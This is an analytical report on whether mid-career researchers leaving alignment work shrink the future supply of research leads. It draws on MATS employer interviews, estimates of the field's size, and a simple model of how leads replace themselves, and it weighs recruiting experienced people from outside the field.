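# How mid-career exits affect the supply of senior alignment researchers

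## How researchers become research leads, and why leads are scarce

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and how to tell when they do not. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers the security of AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, and policy on catastrophic risks. Both depend on research leads, who choose research directions and are responsible for a team's work. Leads are mostly people who already had several years of research experience before taking the role, so the number of leads in 2030 depends partly on how many of today's experienced researchers stay.

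One claim about mid-career exits is that when a researcher quits the field shortly before they would have begun to lead, the field loses both their own work and the future leads they would have trained, so the pool of leads and mentors shrinks by more than the number who left. One objection is that organizations can replace experienced people by promoting juniors, recruiting from other professions or handing more of the work to AI. Another is that people who leave keep using their experience somewhere that matters. Nobody has published the whole argument for the claim in one place. Its premises come from separate works on hiring, training and retention, and some have much better support than others.

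### From fellowship to research lead

Researchers usually complete a fellowship or a doctorate, take a first job, run their own projects, and then lead a team. The field has no formal career path, however, and people skip steps or move in from software engineering or physics.

A fellowship is a training programme of weeks or months in which newcomers do research under a mentor. MATS, a nonprofit, runs one of the best known. It scheduled its autumn 2026 round for ten weeks, with mentors from companies such as Anthropic and Google DeepMind and smaller groups such as Redwood Research (MATS, 2026). Fellows receive $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. The mentor usually supplies the research question or at least narrows it, and the fellow learns to turn it into experiments, run them and write them up.

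Fellowships can produce good work quickly. Fellows in an Anthropic programme studied what they called subliminal learning, in which a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers develops the same preference, though only if both models share the same base model. But when a fellow completes a strong project under a strong mentor, it is hard to tell how much of the judgment was the fellow's. Hiring managers told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish people who can work independently from people who execute well under close supervision. Some newcomers do more than one programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 alumni, found that 13 had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, another research programme.

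The doctorate is the slower route. A doctoral student spends years on one line of work and by the end normally has to find and defend their own questions, which is closer to what a lead does. Funding for doctorates in safety has become less certain. The Future of Life Institute's fellowships have supported doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in the field since 2021, but the institute took no applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsidered the programme.

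In a first job, people usually work on an agenda that someone else set. This stage teaches most of the skills that employers told MATS candidates lacked: navigating a large codebase, learning existing infrastructure quickly, coordinating with other teams, and judging whether code needs to last for years or only a week. Much of this is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. MATS used the word "tacit" specifically for policy work, where reading can't teach newcomers how an agency really operates or when a proposal has a chance.

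Once researchers begin to run projects alone, they need research taste, which is judgment about which questions and experiments are worth the time. This includes scoping a project so that it can be finished and dropping one that won't be. MATS called it "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill" to cultivate, and nobody seems to have a reliable course for it. People acquire it by running many experiments, seeing which ones mattered, and arguing about the results with others who have done the same. This takes up the time of those experienced researchers as well as the learner's own.

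Leading a team also means choosing questions for others, noticing when someone has been stuck for too long, judging a result without redoing the work, and deciding whom to hire. Many people become leads without having sought the role. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 career review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes a field with many early-career people and few seasoned managers, where experienced staff sometimes manage because nobody else can. It recommends that people with management experience join the field to relieve them.

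A research manager can take on part of the lead's work by supporting researchers with planning, feedback and coordination, without necessarily setting the research direction. A good research manager need not be a great researcher, according to 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, published in January 2026. Former project managers and executive coaches can do well in the role. The job is still hard to fill because it requires some familiarity with safety research as well as management experience, and because most people who care about the subject want to do the research themselves. Hiring a research manager also doesn't remove the hardest part of the lead's job, which is deciding what the team should work on.

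### Mid-career, and two kinds of exit

Five years of experience can make someone senior in AI safety because so few people have been in the field longer, whereas in most sciences a person five years out of a doctorate is still junior. 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few dozen people worked full time on risks from advanced AI in 2017. A mid-career researcher in this field is roughly three to eight years into research and can run a project alone, but does not yet lead others or has only just begun to.

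Writers on AI safety careers often use "mid-career" differently. *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* uses "mid-career professionals" for people with experience in fields such as information security, economics and communications who might move into AI safety. 80,000 Hours also asks for more mid-career professionals, meaning experienced managers. These people matter to the question of who could replace departing researchers, but they are not the people whose exits this report examines.

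A field exit means leaving alignment and AI safety work altogether, while an employer exit means leaving one organization but staying in the field. An employer exit can add to the supply of leads. For example, Beth Barnes left OpenAI in 2022 and founded METR, a nonprofit that independently tests what new AI models can do and now employs about 35 people. A researcher who moves from a company's alignment team to its product team has made a field exit, but the company's turnover figures would not show it. Counting resignations as losses to the field will therefore overstate some losses and miss others.

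### Two rounds of interviews

The most direct evidence that leads are scarce comes from MATS, which has twice asked employers in the field what kind of people they need. In the winter and spring of 2024, its staff held 31 anonymous interviews with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy specialists, each lasting between half an hour and two hours. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman conducted 23 more interviews for MATS and wrote up the results. He spoke with hiring managers, research leads and funders from AI companies, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies.

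Both rounds sort researchers into types:

- Iterators run experiments quickly and well on an agenda that already exists.
- Connectors work out new agendas, or whole new approaches, by joining theory to experiment.
- Amplifiers know enough of the technical work to be useful in it but contribute most as managers, coordinators and communicators.

These are rough types, and people move between them. A research lead needs the judgment of a Connector or a very experienced Iterator, and a fair amount of what makes a good Amplifier. Several employers said in 2024 that people with strong research vision tend not to be willing to compromise. That alone would keep the supply of leads small. MATS also concluded that year that Iterators with enough experience often fit roles that seem to call for a Connector. If so, many future leads are now Iterators a few years into their first or second job. When people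 leave the field at that point, it loses potential leads whom no employer would yet have listed as leads.

MATS began the first round to check the common claim that a lack of research leadership is the main thing holding AI safety back, and found it only partly true. Organizations with fewer than ten staff usually had a founder with an agenda and wanted Iterators to pursue it. Leadership became scarce as organizations grew towards twenty people, and even then employers asked for management skill more often than for new ideas. Many interviewees wanted about fifty more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors.

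By late 2025, employers still preferred Iterators, but the scarcity of senior people who could supervise them had become a major bottleneck for technical organizations. Most of those organizations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the day-to-day experimental work. The second report explains fairly clearly why the scarcity makes hiring so selective.

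Mentoring capacity, the number of less experienced people that the available leads can supervise well at one time, limits junior hiring. A new hire who needs guidance every few days takes up one of those places, while someone who can set their own direction uses almost no capacity. So an organization that has money to hire but no free places will pass over a promising junior and wait for someone who needs little supervision, which in practice means someone already experienced. MATS calls the result "hyper-selectivity".

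A bad hire also does more harm under these conditions, because it wastes supervision that the organization cannot get elsewhere. Employers respond by relying on references. They give more weight to a trusted colleague who has worked directly with the candidate than to credentials, interviews or even publications. General academic praise counts for little ("every professor says their students are brilliant"). But a newcomer can earn such a reference only by working for some months with an established researcher, so getting hired depends on the same people who are too busy to supervise new staff. Fellowships are valuable to employers largely because they arrange those months of work in advance.

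Some of the larger organizations in the second round could have supervised more people but could not hire them because of internal limits on headcount, so having more leads would not have increased their hiring.

The interviews are good evidence that employers experience a shortage of supervisors, and the mechanism is plausible, but they are poor evidence of the shortage's size. MATS itself describes the second study as a synthesis of impressions, not quantitative work. It chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field, and it has not checked how well the predictions in its first report held up. As a training body that depends on donations, it also has an obvious interest in the view that the field needs better training. Asking existing employers what they lack may also understate the field's need for people with their own agendas, because an organization that grew up around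 one founder's agenda has little reason to say it needs a second person with one.

MATS did not ask in either round how many researchers had left, at what stage, or what happened to the people they had been supervising. This is the larger gap in the evidence for the claim about exits. The MATS findings support the premise that leads are scarce, but they don't show whether departures contribute to the scarcity, since a field that doubled in three years would be short of experienced people even if nobody had left.

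Other sources agree with MATS, but not all of them are independent of it. The January 2026 article by 80,000 Hours reports a conversation with Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS and guided both studies. An April 2026 review of about three years of public writing on hiring in AI safety also found plenty of young technical researchers and too few seniors to mentor them, but it warned that much of the material came from Kidd and MATS. Barnes's account is more independent. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of an August interview with Business Insider, reports that METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and still cannot fill its posts. Barnes would like a team several times larger and can raise the money for it, but says the limit is the pool of available people. This concerns qualified researchers in general, so it is only indirect evidence about leads.

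### How large the field is

Most estimates of the field's size are based on counts by Stephen McAleese, which 80,000 Hours also uses. McAleese lists organizations known for AI safety work and estimates each one's staff in full-time equivalents (two half-time posts count as one).

| Year | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 300 | about 100 | about 400 |
| 2025 | about 600 | about 500 | about 1,100 |

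The method misses researchers at universities and companies who do safety work without the label, and it probably overcounts staff at some broad policy institutes where only some of them work on AI risk. One technical safety academic who commented on the 2025 figures expected the undercount to be the bigger error. In August 2026, *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* gave a figure of "roughly 1,100 to a few thousand", which repeats the old count as the lower bound and adds a guess for the upper one.

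These numbers are rough, but they suggest that leads are scarce largely because few people have been in the field for long. If about 400 people worked in the field in 2022, then at most about 400 of the 1,100 in 2025 could have had three years in it, and on the technical side at most 300 of 600. Only the few dozen from 2017 could have had eight. The actual numbers are lower, because some of the 2022 group must have left since. Some newcomers bring research experience from elsewhere, mostly from machine learning, and this raises the number of people who can run a project. It does less to raise the number who know the field's own open problems and its people. Most of the next leads must therefore come from a group of a few hundred, and a few dozen field exits would noticeably shrink it.

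### Many applicants and few leads

There is no shortage of entry-level researchers. According to 80,000 Hours, Kairos and Constellation, two organizations that run training programmes, estimate that AI safety will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, and other estimates from the same spring go up to 2,500. That is about twice the number of people who held full-time posts in the whole field in 2025. Far more people apply than are accepted; Pivotal, which runs a research fellowship, estimates that programmes like its own accept between 1 and 5 percent of applicants. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, was written because programmes have so many applicants to reject.

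A field can have both this queue and a shortage of leads, because applicants are several years behind leads in experience and the number of leads limits how fast they can move up. McAleese's counts imply that technical posts grew by about 21 percent a year, or some 125 new posts on a base of 600. The odds for the year's 2,000 fellows are better than those figures suggest, because some are policy researchers, some will take a second fellowship before looking for work, and the count misses some employers, but they are still long. More leads would improve them. If each lead can supervise five people, ten more leads would open fifty places, while a thousand more applicants would open none and leave more applications for senior staff to read.

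The scarce resource is absorption, the rate at which a working unit can turn newcomers into experienced members. Money can raise this rate only slowly. An employer can advertise a senior post tomorrow, but anyone able to fill it had to start years ago, and 80,000 Hours observes that the few strong candidates tend to hold several offers. When one organization hires such a candidate from another, the field gains no leads. The same shortage appears outside research. The policy institute IAPS drew thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it.

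Plenty of people are willing to mentor, which fits poorly with a shortage of leads. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in the summer of 2022, but only 27 percent of those who applied for its winter 2026 programme. Perhaps most of the rejected applicants were not yet good enough at mentoring, or worked on topics that MATS ranked lower, or perhaps the programme ran out of places for fellows. A lack of skilled mentors would fit a shortage of leads, but a lack of places would not, and the acceptance rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

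Over the long run, the supply of leads depends on how many future leads each current lead brings into the field, on average. Nobody has measured this replacement ratio for AI safety. It depends on how many people a lead trains and how many of them stay long enough to become leads. Admitting more fellows raises the ratio only if leads have time to train them.

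## The case that mid-career losses compound

The argument that losing mid-career researchers does lasting harm to the supply of leads has three premises:

1. Most research leads come from people who have already spent several years doing research in the field.
2. The number of leads limits how many newcomers the field can train.
3. Training someone to replace a mid-career researcher takes years.

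If all three are true, a researcher who quits in year four deprives the field of a probable future lead and of the newcomers that lead would have trained, some of whom would have become leads themselves. The shortfall therefore keeps growing after the departure. If the number of newcomers who get trained doesn't depend on the number of leads, the field still loses a probable lead, but the shortfall soon stops growing as a share of the total.

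### Support for the premises

Hardly anyone disputes that leads come from the ranks of experienced researchers, but nobody has counted how many do. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of public writing on hiring in the field, states only a belief that a significant share of the people who run AI safety nonprofits are or used to be researchers. Training programmes mostly select for research skill, so researchers are the people available when an organization needs a leader. According to the review, a shortage of leaders is hard to see from outside because a researcher may take the job out of duty when an organization cannot find a new head.

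There are exceptions. Over four years, around 10 percent of MATS alumni (some 45 of 446) have co-founded an organization. Unless they brought experience from elsewhere, they became responsible for other people's work quite early.

The premise that the number of leads limits how many people can be trained rests mostly on what employers told MATS in late 2025 about the shortage of supervisors. The employers also warned that growing too quickly can overwhelm an organization's senior staff. *Interviews on Improving the AI Safety Pipeline*, an older source, records the view that training is the hardest part of setting up a new research organization. Newcomers need a mental model of both AI and the safety problem, and the easiest way to get one is to copy it from someone who has it, as new fighter pilots learn by flying with experienced ones.

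Economists have studied a similar limit in companies. Edith Penrose argued in 1959 that a lack of managers is usually the main thing that slows a firm's growth. Tan and Mahoney (2007) explain the reasoning: expansion needs managers who know the firm from the inside, and a firm can't hire such people from outside, so its experienced managers limit how much it can take on at once. New managers make this worse at first because they take up the experienced ones' time. A firm that has just grown fast therefore has to slow down in the next period or let its existing work suffer. *Examining the Penrose effect in an international business context* defines this as the "Penrose effect".

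The comparison fits a single organization better than a whole field. An alignment organization can hire an experienced lead from a competitor, and much of what that person knows will still be useful. The field as a whole can only hire from outside, which helps less the more a lead's experience has to be specific to AI safety. If a good manager from an ordinary machine learning group can supervise safety newcomers after a few months, the field can take on many more newcomers than a count of its own leads would suggest.

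Estimates of how long training takes are guesses. *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?*, an older forum post, assumes that members of a student group need five years to become capable researchers, and notes that the path would be longer if people usually took ten years to become effective. One reader had the impression that many of the leading safety researchers did strong work within about a year of starting. Both could be right, since doing good research takes less experience than directing other people's. But if a talented person can lead after two or three years, people who leave are much easier to replace.

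### Arguments for spending more on people already in the field

Two people made the case for retention in August 2026, and neither relied on compounding. Julian Hazell heads AI strategy at the Astralis Foundation and used to make grants at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Hazell argues that because the field pays a great deal to bring new people in, it should in principle be willing to pay as readily to help existing people who get less done because of stress, burnout or anxiety. An AI model's rough estimate put the loss at 6 to 7 percent of the workforce's total output, with an 80 percent interval from about 3 to 13 percent, and Hazell suspects it is higher. By what Hazell admits is loose arithmetic, recovering one percentage point would be worth at least millions of dollars to the field and perhaps tens of millions.

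In a field of about 1,100 full-time posts, one percentage point is the work of eleven people. Recovering that much work for $3 million would cost about $270,000 per post, less than METR's top salary.

Hazell uses the cost of recruiting someone to measure what their work is worth. But funders may be paying too much for recruiting, in which case they should spend less on it. Recruiting may also turn up someone exceptional, and funders may value that chance more than an average member's output. Money spent on retention goes largely to people who would have stayed anyway. Suppose that 10 people in 100 leave each year, and that a benefit offered to all 100 persuades two of those 10 to stay. The field then pays for 50 people's benefits for each person it keeps. That may still be worthwhile if the benefit is a better manager, but probably not if it is a large bonus.

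A reader raised another difficulty with Hazell's proposal. People change careers and work hard in this field because they believe the stakes are extremely high, and that belief also causes much of the stress. It may be hard to reduce the stress without weakening the motivation.

The other case came from someone who had spent the summer in a residency at Constellation, an office shared by people from many AI safety organizations. Training programmes can easily count applications, completed fellowships and job placements, but nobody gets similar credit when a researcher stays effective for five years because they found a suitable role and a decent manager. Someone who leaves a job after six months still counts as a successful placement. The writer had seen one well-connected resident arrive ready to make a major life change for the field, burn out within the summer and move back towards a conventional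 career.

The evidence here comes from a few months of observing one unusually intense place. The writer was unsure how large the problem is and did not call for moving large sums into staff wellbeing. The point about measurement still holds, because a field that counts entrants but not leavers will tend to spend its money on entrants, even if another use would be better.

Some of the residents complained that the more senior people they worked with set unclear expectations and followed through unreliably on anything that wasn't urgent. If overstretched leads supervise badly, and bad supervision drives people out, then exits that leave too few leads will cause more exits. This would make compounding worse than in the model below, which leaves the effect out. Nobody has tested for this effect in AI safety.

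### A model of the supply of leads

Nobody seems to have published a model of this process for AI safety. The simplest one that includes all three premises needs five quantities:

- L(t) is the number of leads in year t.
- k is the number of newcomers each lead brings into the field per year.
- T is the number of years between entering the field and becoming a lead.
- s is the share of newcomers who stay for those T years and become leads.
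- d is the share of leads who leave each year.

Next year's leads are this year's leads who stay, plus the newcomers who entered T years earlier and lasted:

L(t+1) = (1 − d)·L(t) + k·s·L(t+1−T)

If a lead has a chance d of leaving each year, they stay for 1/d years on average. If they bring in k newcomers a year, that makes k/d newcomers in total. If a share s of those become leads, each lead produces k·s/d later leads on average. The pool of leads grows when this replacement ratio is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

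How fast the pool grows depends on the delay as well, because this year's new leads come from the smaller pool of leads that existed T years ago. Over time, growth settles at the yearly rate g that satisfies

1 + g = (1 − d) + k·s·(1 + g)^(1−T)

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. Suppose each lead brings in one newcomer every two years (k = 0.5), 10 percent of leads leave each year (d = 0.1), and it takes six years to become a lead (T = 6). If newcomers also leave at 10 percent a year, the share who become leads is 0.9⁶, or 0.53. If their exit rate doubles to 20 percent in years four, five and six and nothing else changes, the share falls to 0.9³ × 0.8³, or 0.37.

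| | 10% leave every year | 20% leave in years four to six |
|---|---|---|
| Share who become leads (s) | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Replacement ratio (k·s/d) | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Yearly growth in leads | 8.0% | 4.8% |
| Years for leads to double | about 9 | about 15 |

The higher exit rate reduces the number of new leads from each group of entrants by 30 percent, but reduces the growth rate by 40 percent and adds six years to the doubling time. To make up for this through recruitment alone, each lead would have to bring in a newcomer every 17 months instead of every 24, a 42 percent increase in the recruitment rate. That is difficult if leads are already supervising as many people as they can, but fairly easy otherwise.

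The pool still grows in both columns. It would shrink only if fewer than one newcomer in five became a lead, which at a constant rate means losing about 24 percent every year. Losing leads also slows growth a lot in this model. If 15 percent of leads left each year instead of 10, and mid-career exits did not rise, the number of leads would take about 13 years to double. An organization that concentrates on keeping its four-year researchers and neglects its leads could lose most of what it gains.

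### Whether 10 percent a year is realistic

In academic science, the average exit rate is close to the one in the example. Boothby, Milojević and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent churn of early career researchers*, used the publication records of 3.5 million researchers in the United States and treated each person's last paper as the end of their career. Between 1990 and 2010, an average of 11 percent left each year. The rate was 13 percent in chemistry and 7 percent in earth and space science. This measure only roughly applies to AI safety, because a chemist who stops publishing may still be doing research at a company and the study excluded everyone who had published only one paper.

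The timing of exits over a career fits the argument less well. Boothby and colleagues found that exit rates were highest in the first years and that each further year of publishing made a person more likely to continue. In the example, exits rise in years four to six. That could happen in alignment if mid-career researchers burn out or if AI companies hire them for other work, but it is the opposite of the usual pattern in science, so the claim needs evidence from alignment itself.

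Evidence from effective altruism, a movement from which AI safety draws many of its people, also suggests that committed people tend to stay. Benjamin Todd's review of surveys of the movement, *More empirical data on value drift* (2020), counted people as having dropped out if they had stopped both engaging with the community and working in careers it considers high-impact. The review concluded that highly engaged people dropped out at a lower rate than earlier estimates had suggested. Someone with four years in alignment research is presumably highly engaged.

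The closest figure for AI safety comes from MATS, which reports that about 80 percent of its alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. A steady loss of 10 percent a year would leave 81 percent after two years, so the figure is compatible with the example. But the rest include both people who left the field and people who never found a job in it. A MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025 had only 123 respondents, and *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the answers, warns that engaged and successful alumni were much more likely to reply. Most alumni also finished too recently to have reached years four to six, the years on which the argument depends.

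### What a single departure costs

If researchers have a 10 percent chance of leaving each year and become leads after six years, someone who leaves at the end of year three had a 73 percent chance of becoming a lead. A new entrant has a 53 percent chance, so it takes an average of 0.73 / 0.53 = 1.37 entrants to replace the person who left. Entrants also need six years to become leads, while the researcher who left needed only three more, so the replacement arrives three years late.

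Researchers become harder to replace as they gain experience. Replacing someone who leaves at the end of year five takes 1.69 entrants and five extra years. The number of entrants needed depends only on how many people drop out in the early years. If half of all entrants left before year three, each departure at that point would take two entrants to replace.

Replacements also use up supervision. If each lead can bring in one newcomer every two years, 1.37 newcomers take up one lead's entire intake for 2.7 years. Combined with Hazell's reasoning, the model implies that a funder should be willing to pay at least 1.37 times as much to keep a researcher who would otherwise leave after year three as to bring one newcomer into the field, and more once it counts the delay and the supervision.

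Mid-career exits can also shrink the next generation of leads. A researcher at the end of year three has a 73 percent chance of becoming a lead, and in the example each lead produces 2.7 later leads, so if the researcher leaves, the field can expect to lose about 1.9 later leads too. But this figure assumes that everyone the researcher would have brought in is lost. Some of them would have found another supervisor, and if all of them would have, the loss to the next generation is zero.

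### When losses compound and when they don't

Losses compound only if the number of newcomers depends on the number of leads. The equation represents this dependence with the term k·s·L(t+1−T), where intake is a multiple of the leads the field had T years earlier. If something else determines intake, such as the money available for salaries, the same exits still reduce new leads by 30 percent, but they do not reduce later recruitment.

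The table below starts from 100 leads and a pool growing at 8 percent a year. In both cases where exits rise, 30 percent fewer people become leads from the first year on. The last column assumes that the rise in exits doesn't affect how many newcomers arrive.

| Years after exits rise | Leads if exits had not risen | Leads if they limit intake | Leads if something else limits intake |
|---|---|---|---|
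| 10 | 217 | 154 | 163 |
| 20 | 470 | 245 | 334 |
| 30 | 1,019 | 391 | 717 |

The shortfall levels off at 30 percent if something other than leads limits intake. If leads limit intake, the shortfall reaches 29 percent after ten years, 48 percent after twenty and 62 percent after thirty, and keeps growing.

Compounding takes a long time to show. The two cases are identical for the first six years, because everyone who becomes a lead in that period entered before exits rose, and they differ by only nine leads after ten years. So the claim that mid-career exits do serious damage over a decade hardly depends on compounding. The higher exit rate directly causes a 30 percent loss of new leads, which is serious by itself. Over thirty years, whether leads limit intake makes a very large difference. But employers told MATS that they expect to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two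 to five years, as AI takes it over, and anyone who expects the field to be unrecognizable by 2035 has little reason to care about the later rows of the table.

In academia, for example, the number of senior posts limits how many people can become senior researchers. Larson, Ghaffarzadegan and Xue (2013), in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings*, adapted the reproduction number from epidemiology, which is the average number of new cases that each case causes, to count how many new doctorates a professor produces over a career. An engineering professor in the United States produced 7.8 on average. Only one of those graduates can take over the professor's post, so if the number of posts does not grow, only 12.8 percent can become professors. More recent figures in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States* show that the reproduction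 number for engineering as a whole rose from 2006 to about 2015 and then stayed level. Averages for 2006 to 2021 ranged from 2.5 in architectural engineering to 17.3 in environmental engineering.

When a promising young engineer leaves such a system, somebody else gets the post, so the number of professors doesn't fall even in proportion to the exits, let alone by more. The university may get a slightly worse professor. AI safety also has many applicants for junior posts, but its senior posts are going unfilled, so it is short of qualified people more than of posts. If the field's funding stopped growing, it could start to resemble engineering within a few years.

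Vacancies also drive recruitment in the equation that Boothby and colleagues use for science as a whole. They define a replacement rate as the number of people entering the workforce in a year divided by the number leaving (the replacement ratio used here is different because it counts only leads). The workforce's annual growth rate is then the exit rate × (replacement rate − 1). With an average exit rate of 11 percent and an average replacement rate of 1.26, the workforce grows about 3 percent a year. If the replacement rate stays at 1.26, a higher exit rate means faster growth, because more than one person enters for each person who leaves. The equation does not explain why people enter, but Boothby and colleagues found that entries and exits rose together over time, as would happen if vacancies determined how many people entered.

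### Which kind of field AI safety is

The interviews with employers support the view that the number of leads limits intake, at least for permanent jobs. Evidence from fellowships points the other way. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders*, a November 2025 post, that applications from would-be mentors were growing 2.2-fold a year and applications from would-be fellows 1.8-fold, while the number of researchers working in the field was growing only 1.25-fold. If willing mentors were the scarcest input, their number should not be growing faster than the other two groups. Kidd blames a shortage of training programmes and organization founders.

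The number of fellows per mentor has also fallen. In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had 63 fellows and 20 mentors, about three fellows each. By 2026, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, a typical round had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. If money and space allowed, MATS could presumably take many more fellows before its mentors were as busy as in 2023–24. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also notes that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which suggests they don't find enough applicants they want.

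This evidence doesn't settle the question for jobs, because supervising a fellow for three months is a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee for years. Someone who can supervise a fellow part-time may not have time to supervise an employee. The falling ratio of fellows to mentors could even reflect scarcity, if mentors have become so busy that each can manage only one fellow. In the model, k should count people who enter the field to stay, and nobody has published a figure for how many of them each lead brings in.

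Some people also start without a lead. When MATS asked its winter 2023–24 fellows what they would have done without the program, 24 percent said independent alignment research without a mentor. They might have learned more slowly or given up sooner, but they would still have entered the field.

Organizations can take in more people per lead by supervising each one less, but a smaller share would later become leads. In the discussion under Kidd's post, a critic argued that the typical MATS participant had become worse over successive rounds, and that many could no longer explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd disagreed, citing rising mentor ratings, job placements and coding scores. Kidd did expect a trade-off at SPAR, a remote, part-time program that had accepted about 300 people in its latest round, roughly three times as many as MATS. Kidd would bet that their average research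 impact was significantly lower. If that is right, doubling intake without adding leads would produce fewer than twice as many future leads, though probably still more than before.

### The field has grown faster than the model allows

Leads grow by 8 percent a year in the example, while technical posts in the field have grown by about 21 percent a year. The 21 percent figure comes from a curve that Stephen McAleese fitted to the staff counts in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), where the number of technical organizations grew by 24 percent a year. Staff may have grown faster than the curve shows, because McAleese gave each organization its current headcount for every year since its founding, which makes the early field look too large. One reader remembered at most 30 people doing this kind of research in 2015, while the curve gives about 50.

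Better retention alone cannot close the gap. If nobody left during the six years before becoming a lead, the number of leads in the example would grow by only 15 percent a year. If people became leads after three years instead of six, the rate would be 17 percent. For the pool to grow by 21 percent with the original exit rates, each lead would have to bring in 1.5 newcomers a year, three times as many as in the example.

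An intake of 1.5 newcomers per lead each year may be close to the truth. The field adds about 125 technical posts a year, and if 10 percent of staff leave, employers need another 60 people to replace them. That works out to nearly two newcomers per lead if there are 100 leads, roughly the number of mentors in a recent MATS round, and about one if there are 200. Mid-career exits look less damaging at this higher intake. Doubling the exit rate in years four to six reduces annual growth from 21 to 16 percent and lengthens the doubling time from 3.6 years to 4.6. The gap between the two paths still widens every year, slightly faster than it does at the lower intake, but the field with more exits reaches any given size a few years late instead of a decade late.

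Many newcomers may also arrive with research experience from machine learning or physics and be able to lead sooner, or money and new organizations may have driven growth more than research leads have. Either would weaken the case for compounding. The field doubled in about three years, when very few of its members had enough experience to lead, so its growth can't have depended entirely on leads it had trained itself.

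The number of staff may also have grown faster than the number of leads. If staff grow by 21 percent a year and leads by 8 percent, each lead has twice as many people to supervise after about six years. This is consistent with the two rounds of MATS interviews, in which employers described a worse shortage of supervisors in the second round than in the first. If so, recent growth is weak evidence about whether the number of leads limits intake in the long run, because the field would have grown by giving each lead more people to supervise.

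A field can keep growing for quite a while by having each senior researcher supervise more people. Boothby and colleagues found that health research grew faster than any other field they studied, at about 5 percent a year, while its share of senior researchers fell and its share of beginners rose. They suggest that the work may need many people but relatively few experienced researchers to supervise them. It is uncertain whether alignment research can be organized this way, since employers say they lack people who can decide what is worth doing.

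Rapid growth makes mid-career people rare whether or not losses compound. If a field's intake grows by 21 percent a year and 10 percent of its people leave each year, then for every 100 newcomers this year, about 17 people remain from the group that entered six years ago. In a field of constant size, 53 would remain. A dozen resignations among researchers with that much experience would barely change the field's headcount, but could remove a large part of the next year's supply of leads.

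## The case that experienced people can be replaced

The growth model assumes that new leads come only from newcomers who spend six years in the field. Employers can also recruit experienced people from other professions, put researchers in charge of others sooner, or hand part of the lead's work to AI. If these options work well, money can mostly make up for a resignation in year five, and a funder may do better to pay for a replacement than for retention.

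How easily a lead can be replaced depends largely on which part of the job needs filling, because someone who can take over their management work may be no help in choosing research questions.

### Recruiting experienced people from outside the field

Far more people have ten or twenty years of experience outside AI safety than inside it, and the good managers among them wouldn't need six years to learn how to manage. The August 2026 post *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends recruiting such people directly, mainly for communications, operations and management. Its author believes that about a week of reading and a weekend workshop would teach them enough about AI safety. Experienced people also have track records, so recruiters could identify the best and approach them without waiting for applications.

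The plan begins with a workshop to win people over, modeled on an event called Praxis. Its organizers searched a decade of competition results for the most successful debaters, invited them, and gave them some reading and two days of talks with people from the field. A grant then supports anyone who decides to change careers, and finally organizers match each recruit with advisers or a co-founder. According to the post, fellowships do not suit established professionals because they would have to resign and take a large pay cut for three months of work, with no guarantee of a job afterwards.

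One reader doubted the plan but thought someone in operations could start with the basics and learn the rest over time. The same reader argued that most people need help learning a very different way of seeing a problem, and that some obstacles to entry are useful because they select for commitment.

Under this plan the recruit is "a strong executor", and the advisers or co-founder supply the vision. That could produce good organizations, but each one needs somebody who already has sound views about what is worth doing. The plan therefore adds people but also draws on the supply of experienced insiders, and it doesn't directly replace a researcher who was about to become a lead.

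Technical outsiders are a closer match. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for them in consulting firms. They screened 2,121 organizations and found 403 that offered machine learning services, with about 3.27 million employees in total. They then used keyword searches and language models to classify employees' LinkedIn profiles. To count, a person had to be able to train a model like GPT-2 from scratch, turn a written method into working code, and work out why a training run had gone wrong. The central estimate was 1,121 such people (80 percent interval 252 to 3,165), about as many as worked full time in AI safety in 2025.

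Even that wide interval may be too narrow. On 585 hand-labelled profiles, the combined classifier wrongly accepted about 7 percent of those who didn't qualify. At that rate, it would wrongly accept about 240,000 of three million employees. Schons and colleagues corrected for this by assuming how common such talent is in firms of each size, so the total depends heavily on those assumptions. Their method found only nine machine learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 employees, which they attributed to using assumptions meant for consultancies.

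The work trial is better evidence. Schons and colleagues approached 97 companies, more than half from outside the 403, about a two-month alignment project that would begin with three days of paid work. Twenty applied, and eight did the trial in July and August 2025. Each firm had to implement a method of "unlearning", which trains a model to forget chosen material, and fit it into an existing codebase. Three firms scored above 90 percent and received a recommendation, two received a conditional one, and three got none. The firms' prices ranged from $45 to $350 an hour, and two worked free.

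People with no background in alignment can evidently do demanding safety engineering within days. But the eight firms were a small sample, the most willing of 97, and the organizers gave them the question, the method and the code. Even very capable firms preferred an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the outcomes and take responsibility for the research direction. A funder could hire all five firms that passed and still need a lead for each project.

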